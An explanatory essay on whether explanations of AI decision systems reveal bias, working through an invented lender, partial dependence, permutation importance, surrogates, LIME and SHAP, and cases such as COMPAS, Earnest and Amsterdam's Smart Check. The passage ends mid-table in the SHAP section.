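# Explaining AI decision systems, and whether the explanations reveal the systems' biases

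## Decision systems, kinds of bias and kinds of explanation

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. The model is one part of a *decision system*, which also includes the data behind the model, the threshold that turns its output into a yes or a no, and the procedure staff follow to act on the result. Organisations often have to explain these decisions. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give that person specific reasons, and the lender's staff and regulators want to know how the model works. Research on producing such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

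Decision systems can also disadvantage some groups of people. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that law or policy forbids using as a basis for decisions. Leaving it out of the model does not remove the problem, because the model may still use a *proxy*, a permitted input that carries information about the protected attribute. Home district, for example, is often a proxy for race. The question is whether the explanations would show a reader that a group is disadvantaged, and why.

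### An invented lender

With real systems it is hard to say whether an explanation has missed something, since nobody knows the full cause of the differences between groups. An invented lender, small enough to check by hand, avoids this. It has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Half of each group has steady income (I = 1), independently of where they live. The groups differ only in address: 80% of A and 20% of B live in district 1 (D = 1). The lender computes

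score = 0.2 + 0.4·I + 0.3·D

and approves anyone who scores 0.45 or more. Group is not an input. There are only four kinds of applicant:

| Steady income | Lives in district 1 | Score | Decision | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve | 200 | 50 |
| yes | no | 0.6 | approve | 50 | 200 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | approve | 200 | 50 |
| no | no | 0.2 | reject | 50 | 200 |

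The lender rejects only people who have neither steady income nor an address in district 1. That is 50 people in A and 200 in B, so the approval rates are 90% and 60%. The mean scores are 0.64 and 0.46, and the difference of 0.18 is just the weight on district times the difference in residence, 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2). Income adds nothing to it. Inside district 1 the lender approves everyone from both groups, and outside it exactly half of each, so the 30-point gap runs wholly through district. (The numbers leave open whether people in district 1 repay more reliably, which many would want to know before calling the gap unfair.)

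### Where bias enters

Different sources of bias need different remedies, so the usual diagnosis of "biased data" is too coarse to act on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identify six sources of harm across a model's life cycle, and a 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, lists seven. For example, more pictures of women may fix a smile detector that was trained on too few, but more records of the same kind will not fix a hiring model trained on ratings that undervalue women.

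Bias can enter before anyone fits a model. Some people may be missing from the data or scarce in it, which is a *representation gap*. The label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, may contain errors that differ between groups, which is *label bias*. The choice of inputs can also introduce bias. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly measured input can carry the effects of past discrimination. The invented lender's district may be such an input.

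*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the lender Upstart, proposes a test of whether an input is linked to a group strongly enough to count as a proxy. The test takes the range of the input's values where members of the group are most concentrated, and divides the odds of membership there by the odds in the whole population. The result, a Bayes factor, measures how much the input reveals about group membership. Outside district 1, the invented lender has 400 applicants from B and 100 from A. Those odds are 4 to 1, compared with even odds overall, so district has a factor of 4. Income has a factor of 1, so it carries no information about group. Sharma prefers this ratio to a fixed cut-off such as "95% of the people here belong to the group", because that cut-off corresponds to a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes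 up 3%. Proxies for small minorities would almost never reach it. The organisation still has to choose the factor at which it acts. The invented lender would flag district at a limit of 3 but not at a limit of 5.

The fitted model can add bias, for instance when one formula covers groups for whom the same input means different things. The threshold can also affect bias, and it gets less attention than it deserves. If the invented lender raised its threshold from 0.45 to 0.55, it would approve exactly the people with steady income, 50% of each group, and the gap would vanish with the model unchanged. At 0.7 it would approve 40% of A and 10% of B, and the gap would return to 30 points. Finally, people can add bias through how they use the output, as when a judge reads a risk score in a way its designers did not expect.

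Bias can enter a single system by several of these routes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations is a court filing that sets out allegations Earnest denies. It describes a refinancing model that used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as an input until September 2017. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points because of this input. A separate rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest assessed their creditworthiness. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest then designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions, including those left to underwriters' discretion. Under the settlement, which the office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5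 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest pays $2.5 million and stops using both the default-rate input and the immigration rule.

### Two ways to measure it

The *outcome gap* is the difference between groups A and B in the rate of favourable decisions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B), where Ŷ = 1 means approval. For the invented lender, it is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines demographic parity as equality of the two rates, so the outcome gap is also called the demographic parity gap. Auditors often use the ratio of the rates instead, and the "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The invented lender's ratio is 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67.

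Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, because in small groups chance alone can produce a large gap. With 500 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around the invented lender's gap runs from about 25 to 35 points. With 20 in each, the same approval rates would give an interval from about 5 to 55 points. Ferrara also notes that the gap can be zero even when treatment is unequal, if a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another and the two effects cancel.

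A *paired-input test* checks individual cases by running the system on two inputs that differ in one characteristic and comparing the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Each model received 24,024 pairs of job candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and had to give a yes or no to a phone screen for each candidate. The racial gap is calculated from the pairs in which only one candidate got a yes. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names.

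The format of such a test matters, though. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models in hiring, lending and medical triage, again varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Listing a candidate first changed the outcome about as much as any demographic effect they measured. When they asked the models an open question about the purpose of the undisguised requests, 89% of the answers named a fairness or bias test, so it is doubtful how far a finding of no bias in those requests applies to ordinary use.

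A more basic limit of the paired-input test is that it finds the invented lender's bias only if the tester already suspects the right input. Changing only an applicant's group alters none of the 1,000 decisions, because group is not an input. Changing the district reverses the decision for all 500 applicants without steady income. The outcome gap shows that something is wrong, but not which input is responsible.

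US law makes a related distinction between *disparate treatment*, the use of a protected attribute or a proxy for it, and *disparate impact*, a neutral-looking process with unequal results. In credit, a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed disparate impact from the bureau's regulation on equal credit opportunity. KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment stays. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. If they do, a 30-point gap will not be enough for a federal equal credit opportunity claim, and the claim will depend largely on the gap's cause, which an explanation might be expected to identify.

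### Three levels of explanation

A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over all its cases, and a *local explanation* describes why it gave one particular output. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), developers and validators mostly need global explanations, while the staff who operate a system and the people it makes decisions about need local ones. A *user-specific explanation* has content and form chosen for one kind of reader or one person. In medicine, for example, a clinician wants to inspect what each input contributed, whereas a patient needs accessible wording that does not alarm (*Who Are You Explaining To?*, 2026). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites psychological work in which the learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation.

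The invented lender's formula is a complete global explanation of its decisions. It shows that district has a weight of 0.3, but it doesn't show where the members of each group live, and without that information a reader cannot work out the gap between the groups.

Local explanations are commonly one of two kinds. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. In the loan example, it could be "with steady income, your score would have been 0.6 and we would have approved the loan", or "with an address in district 1, it would have been 0.5", which is also enough for approval. All 250 rejected applicants have the same inputs, so a method that works from those inputs gives them all the same explanation, whichever group they belong to.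 The bias is in how many people in each group receive it, 200 in B and 50 in A, and no single letter includes those numbers. A user-specific explanation for a regulator could give the approval rates by group, if someone chose to include them.

The lender's formula is an *interpretable model*, which means it is simple enough for a person to read exactly how it works. Many models in use are far too complex for that, so their owners rely on *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method computes after training. One such method fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The surrogate's *fidelity* is how often the two models give the same output. Language models can also write out their own reasons, which is called *self-explanation*.

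### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what drove the model's output, and *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must keep these two properties apart. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome. Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would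 learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would misrepresent the model's reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same caution to interpretable models. Many researchers treated attention weights, the numbers in a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others, as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on that. Because explanations simplify, Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and call for judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead. That degree is still hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only indirectly, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

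In the Earnest case, a drop-down menu led to unfaithful explanations. Staff who declined an application by hand chose the reasons from this menu. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, including the college default rate. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. An applicant marked down because of their college could therefore receive a believable letter that gave a different reason and left out the input the office regarded as discriminatory.

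But a faithful explanation can also fail to reveal a bias. If the invented lender truthfully tells a rejected applicant that both income and district counted, the applicant still does not learn that district correlates with group. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) formally defines such cases: an explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute, yet all the real people to whom it applies share the same value of that attribute. In the paper's credit example, the explanation of a favourable rating does not mention gender but applies only to men. The definition is strict enough to exclude "lives in district 1", which applies to 400 people in A and 100 in B, even though it accounts for the whole gap.

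### What researchers claim explanations do for fairness

Hopes for explanations have run well ahead of these distinctions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, started from 1,003 records, followed citations in both directions, and ended with 175 papers that make some claim about explanations and fairness. They sorted the claims into seven types. Explanations supposedly

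- help to achieve fairness in general;
- let people report on formal fairness, meaning a mathematical criterion such as a zero outcome gap;
- let people analyse where formal unfairness comes from;
- let people reduce it;
- inform human judgement of whether a system is fair;
- make people perceive a system as fairer;
- let people build their own, unformalised ideas of fairness into a system.

Deck and colleagues call many of the claims "vague and simplistic". Some papers treat explanation as a precondition of fairness and others treat it as a guarantee. The invented lender is a counterexample to both. Anyone with the list of decisions and each applicant's group can find the 30-point gap by counting, without an explanation, and the gap persists even though the formula is fully transparent.

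Their objection to the reporting claim is more technical, and it matters most for bias. People often check how much weight an explanation gives to the protected attribute and read a low weight as a sign of fairness. They argue that a low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes, because other inputs may encode the same information. The invented lender, for example, gives group a weight of exactly zero. Deck and colleagues also question whether using a protected attribute is always wrong. Where the same test score predicts different results in different groups, a model that uses group membership may treat the disadvantaged group better. On perceptions, they cite experiments in which explanations made people see a system as fairer even when the scenario had presented it as unfair. They suggest that a better aim is for people to think a system fair only when it is.

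The survey's database search dates from September 2022, so it offers little evidence on self-explanations by current language models. Deck and colleagues still regard explanations as one tool among many. They ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to name the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits. For the invented lender, that means asking which explanation, used by whom, would reveal both the 30-point gap and the role of district in it.

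## Explaining the whole model

The invented lender's 30-point gap concerns all 1,000 applicants, so a global explanation seems the natural place to look for it. An organisation can provide such an explanation by using an interpretable model or by applying a post-hoc method to a more complex model.

### Models that people can read

A *scorecard* adds up whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether a released person will be arrested within three years. Prior arrests add points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, though the scorecard looks like something an expert wrote by hand.

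A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements, read from the top. An algorithm called CORELS found Rudin's example in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

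share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

A *generalised additive model* uses curves instead of points:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve depends on one input, so a reader can plot it and see, for instance, how the score changes with age. An *explainable boosting machine* is a model of this kind with curves built from many small decision trees. Training goes through the inputs in turn, adding trees that each correct a little of the remaining error. The model can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs.

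A person needs the model itself to read any of these, and owners often keep it secret. A reader who has the model can easily spot direct use of a protected attribute. For example, the CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but for a woman of that age only if she has more than three prior offences. Bias through a proxy is much harder to see because it appears as an ordinary weight on a permitted input, like the lender's 0.3 for district.

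### Curves for models that nobody can read

*Partial dependence* is the average output of a model when one input has the same value for everyone. An auditor sets the input to a value v for every applicant, leaves the other inputs as they are, runs the model and takes the mean:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ)

Here n is the number of applicants and xᵢ is applicant i's other inputs. Repeating the calculation for each value of v gives a curve. The auditor needs a sample of real inputs and must be able to run the model on altered versions of them, but does not need access to the model's internal workings.

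Moving all the lender's applicants out of district 1 gives a mean score of 0.4, and moving them all in gives 0.7, so the effect of district is 0.3. For income, the mean rises from 0.35 to 0.75, an effect of 0.4. Changing everyone's group leaves the mean at 0.55. These effects match the formula's weights exactly but, like the formula, they do not show where each group lives. If the auditor averages decisions instead of scores, income and district have equal effects, since each raises the approval rate from 50% to 100%.

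Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose the lender changes its model so that district adds 0.3 for people with steady income and subtracts 0.3 for everyone else:

| Applicants | Score outside district 1 | Score in district 1 | Effect of district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with steady income | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 500 without | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

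The curve for district is now flat, which might lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model ignores addresses. Among people with steady income, A's mean score is 0.18 above B's, and among the rest it is 0.18 below. Whether this affects approvals depends on the threshold. At 0.45, the lender would approve everyone with steady income and nobody else, so approval rates would not differ between A and B. At 0.7, it would approve 40% of A and 10% of B, a 30-point gap that the flat curve doesn't show.

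The usual remedy is to plot one line per applicant, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve, before averaging. Here half the curves rise and half fall, which shows that district matters. Colouring them by income would show why they differ, but colouring them by group would not help, because each group has the same mix of rising and falling curves. The auditor still needs the addresses by group to work out who gains.

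Partial dependence has another weakness when inputs go together. Suppose the lender used age and years at the current address. To compute the curve at 30 years, the auditor would have to assign 30 years at one address to applicants aged 22, and average in whatever the model produces for people who cannot exist. *Accumulated local effects* avoid this by making only small changes to realistic cases. The auditor cuts the input's range into intervals, takes the nₖ people whose true value falls in interval k, and averages the change in their scores between its two edges:

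Δₖ = (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(upper edge, xᵢ) − f(lower edge, xᵢ)]

The curve is the running total of these averages, starting from the lowest interval. The method needs the same access as partial dependence. District has only two values, so all the lender's applicants fall in a single interval and the effect is again 0.3. For the changed model, the effect is again zero, because this method averages too.

Both methods try to separate an input's own effect from the effects of variables correlated with it. Analysts usually want that separation, but a proxy causes bias through its correlation with group membership. If a model uses a proxy and not group itself, the partial dependence on group is flat however far apart the groups' mean scores are. A cruder chart of each group's mean score would show the difference.

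### Shuffling an input

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model relies on an input by destroying the information in it. The auditor shuffles that input's values among the applicants, runs the model again and compares the errors:

importance = error after shuffling − error before

This requires running the model and knowing the true outcomes, such as who repaid. The invented lender has no repayment data, but the share of decisions that change can be used in place of the error. Shuffling district affects only the 500 people without steady income, and on average it changes the decision for half of them, or 25% of all applicants. Shuffling income also changes 25%, and shuffling group changes none.

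A feature's importance has no direction, so it cannot show who benefits. But it reveals the effect that the flat curve does not show, because shuffling district in the changed model moves scores by 0.15 on average, just as in the original.

A more serious problem is that importance can fall to zero when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose the lender replaces district with seven inputs that always agree with it, such as the nearest branch or the telephone area code, and gives each a seventh of the 0.3. The decisions stay the same, and so does the gap. But shuffling any one of the seven now changes no decisions, because the other six keep people without steady income in district 1 above the threshold. Each input therefore has an importance of zero. Shuffling all seven together would restore the 25%, but the auditor would have to know that they carry the same information.

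The method is more useful for finding bias if the auditor records the outcome gap after each shuffle instead of the error. Shuffling income leaves the approval rates at 90% and 60%, but shuffling district brings both to about 75%, which identifies district as the source of the gap. The auditor has to know each applicant's group to measure the gap, and many organisations do not record it.

### Surrogates

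To build a surrogate, an analyst collects a set of inputs, records the complex model's output for each, and trains a simple model to predict those outputs instead of the real-world outcomes. The analyst then measures fidelity on cases left out of training. Outsiders who cannot run the complex model can still build a surrogate from released records of its past inputs and scores.

What the surrogate shows about bias depends heavily on which inputs the analyst has. A linear surrogate fitted to the lender's scores using income, district and group gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. An outsider without the addresses would get weights of 0.4 for income and 0.18 for belonging to group A, and this surrogate would account for 77% of the variation in scores. The 0.18 is the true difference between the groups' mean scores, but it is wrong as a description of how the lender calculates a score.

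A surrogate can also err in the other direction. The rule "approve people with steady income" matches 75% of the lender's decisions but doesn't include district. Even a high-fidelity surrogate can give the wrong outcome gap.

### Should important decisions rest only on readable models?

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining complex models after the fact and use interpretable ones instead. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin thinks a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees may rely on different inputs, as the one with a weight on group does. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

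Rudin disputes the standard objection that simple models predict less well, calling it a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a loan application. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which let them find and correct problems in the data. Rudin also notes that if a score uses more than 130 hand-entered factors and the rate of typing errors is 1%, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake, and a secret formula makes those mistakes hard to find.

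Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This looks like the better first step, since it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement in each case. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies profit from keeping formulas secret.

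A different, more recent objection concerns language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that in many domains an interpretable model is no longer an option: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents and leaving the inference to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, which experts specify in advance. Translating text into the network's variables remains an unsolved problem, and a bias could enter at that step, before the part that people can read. The objection is strong for systems that read free text, but it gives a lender whose inputs fit in a table little reason to avoid an interpretable model.

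It is also unclear how much people take in from a readable model. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed explanations of models that predict heart disease to 50 people recruited online. Some explanations listed all the rules for a high-risk prediction, and others gave only the rule that applied to one patient. Most participants preferred the full list. But they made more mistakes about which inputs mattered as the explanations became more complex, and even the largest decision tree had only ten end points. An organisation can publish a readable model with dozens of curves that most readers still misunderstand.

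### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe, has kept the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County under public records law and matched them to criminal records. It then fitted a logistic regression, in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, to data on 6,172 defendants (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The regression estimated the odds of getting a medium or high score instead of a low one from a defendant's race, sex, age, prior offences, type of charge and whether they reoffended within two years.

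The weight for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure follows from the weight only for the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. His predicted chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is White and 26% if he is Black. For people who already have a high chance of a higher score, the same weight makes a smaller relative difference. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* still uses the regression to answer the charge that the journalists had ignored differences in reoffending rates.

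Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that an accurate surrogate with a weight on race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a regression that models age badly can attribute part of age's effect to race. They said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica had used three age bands. The version that Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) published under the same title says instead that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The objection still applies to age bands, because the middle band treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age, and the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White ones.

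To estimate the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted raw COMPAS scores against age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points, where they expected to find people with no criminal history. The edge was a bent line, steepest among the young. They subtracted it from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly, lowering the typical error of their best method from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS has at most a weak dependence on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

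This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Adding race slightly reduced the error for all four methods they tried. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, some of which could be proxies for race. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The missing items also weaken a later study. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) trained boosted trees to imitate COMPAS, then measured the contribution of race using SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributes to one output. Race's contribution averaged 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. They interpreted this as a sign of discrimination, but their surrogate may have used race in place of missing inputs, just as the outsider's surrogate used group in place of district.

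Northpointe replied that the published equation, which shows a straight-line effect of age, was only an informal description. It added that agencies using the score have full access to how it works. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out that defendants do not have this access. They also credit ProPublica with publishing its data and code, which they needed to find the flaws.

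None of this changes ProPublica's simplest finding, which doesn't depend on any assumption about the formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", which is too sweeping if it includes these counts. People dispute what the counts mean. Rudin and colleagues show that a completely transparent rule, "predict arrest for anyone aged 24 or under", also wrongly flags Black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points. Publishing the COMPAS formula would settle whether it uses race or a proxy from the questionnaire, but people would still have to decide whether a gap that comes from age is acceptable.

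### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried what Rudin recommends. Its Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and test results, confirms that the system used an explainable boosting machine. The model had 15 inputs and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

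The first version was biased anyway. The city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Among people whose applications did not merit investigation, the model had flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch applicants. By another measure it was biased against Dutch applicants, since 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch and 13.7% for Dutch applicants.

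It did so by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, those of people with a non-Western nationality now counted for less, and those of people with a Western nationality counted for more. Among the remaining cases, the reverse was true. On the test data, this nearly closed the gap between the two groups. The system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the system treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also described the algorithm as transparent about which data led to a flag.

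In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than intended, and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. That comparison is rough because the sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The city ended the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a difference that the reweighting had increased and that the city had not tested for.

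Both the city and the journalists found these biases by counting errors in each group, not by reading the model's curves. They needed each applicant's nationality, sex and family situation, and whether an investigation was justified, none of which the curves show. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not the reversal. Some of the reversal may be chance in a pilot of this size.

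The reversal is still informative, because the reweighted model had passed the city's test before it failed in the pilot. A model's bias may change when it is applied to different people, even though its curves stay the same. If the invented lender's applicants moved house so that 20% of A and 80% of B lived in district 1, the 30-point gap would favour B instead, with no change to the formula or any of its partial dependence curves.

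## Scoring each input's part in one decision

A feature attribution is meant to show rejected applicants what counted in their own cases, which a global explanation does not do. The example is one of the 200 rejected applicants from group B. This applicant has no steady income (I = 0), lives outside district 1 (D = 0) and has a score of 0.2.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

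L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L is the weighted squared error between g and the complex model f, and Ω penalizes complexity, usually by limiting g to K inputs. The weight π of a copy is exp(−distance²/σ²), so the *kernel width* σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For the rejected applicant's score, LIME gives −0.4 to the lack of steady income and −0.3 to living outside district 1. Group gets zero even if the analyst includes it. The kernel width has no effect here because the formula is already linear. K matters a great deal, because with K = 1 LIME keeps income and drops district, the only input that carries the bias.

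The width starts to matter when LIME explains the decision instead of the score. If the copies switch each input half of the time and all have equal weight, both inputs get −0.5. If each switched input cuts a copy's weight to a ninth, both get −0.9, because the fit then depends mostly on copies with at most one change, and either change alone turns the rejection into an approval.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed how the standard software handles tables of numerical data. By default, it draws 5,000 copies, sorts each input into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, and samples every input independently of the others. Two people in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a small step across the edge of a bin can change the explanation completely. On a model trained on wine data, some coefficients changed sign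 as the kernel width varied. For one linear model, using five bins instead of four made every coefficient in the explanation nearly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default kernel width satisfactory and recommend drawing as many copies as possible.

LIME provably gives a weight of zero, up to sampling noise, to any input the model does not use. This helps keep its explanations faithful to the model, but it also means that LIME will never show group as a factor in the lender's scores, because the lender's model does not use group as an input.

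LIME can still expose a model that relies on the wrong things. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was in effect a proxy for that class, and it stood out because it made no sense as a reason. An address acting as a proxy in a loan decision would look much more reasonable, so a reader could easily overlook it.

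### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. SHAP starts from the average, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, notes how much each one moves the expected score, and averages those movements over every possible order. The contribution of input j is

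φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, and d is the number of inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The *value function* v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. People often cite this result as a reason to prefer SHAP over LIME. But the attributions are unique only once someone has chosen the value function, and there are two common choices.

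The *marginal* version, which many papers call interventional, fills in the unknown inputs with values from other people, whatever the known inputs are. The lender's average score is 0.55. Revealing that the applicant has no steady income lowers the expected score to 0.35, and revealing the address lowers it to 0.20. In the opposite order it goes from 0.55 to 0.40 to 0.20. Either way, income contributes −0.20, district −0.15 and group 0:

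0.55 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.20

Income's contribution under SHAP is half of LIME's −0.4 because SHAP compares the applicant with an average applicant, who has an even chance of steady income, while LIME compares the applicant with someone who has it. SHAP's numbers also depend on whose values replace the inputs it leaves out, which here are those of all 1,000 applicants.

The *conditional* version fills in the unknown inputs only from people who share the known ones:

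v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose the analyst now admits group as a feature. Only 20% of group B live in district 1, compared with 50% of all applicants, so learning that someone belongs to B lowers their expected score by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 before anyone mentions an address. How much credit district gets then depends on which of the two comes first:

| Order | District | Group |
|---|---|---|
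| District before group | −0.15 | 0 |
| Group before district | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Average | −0.105 | −0.045 |

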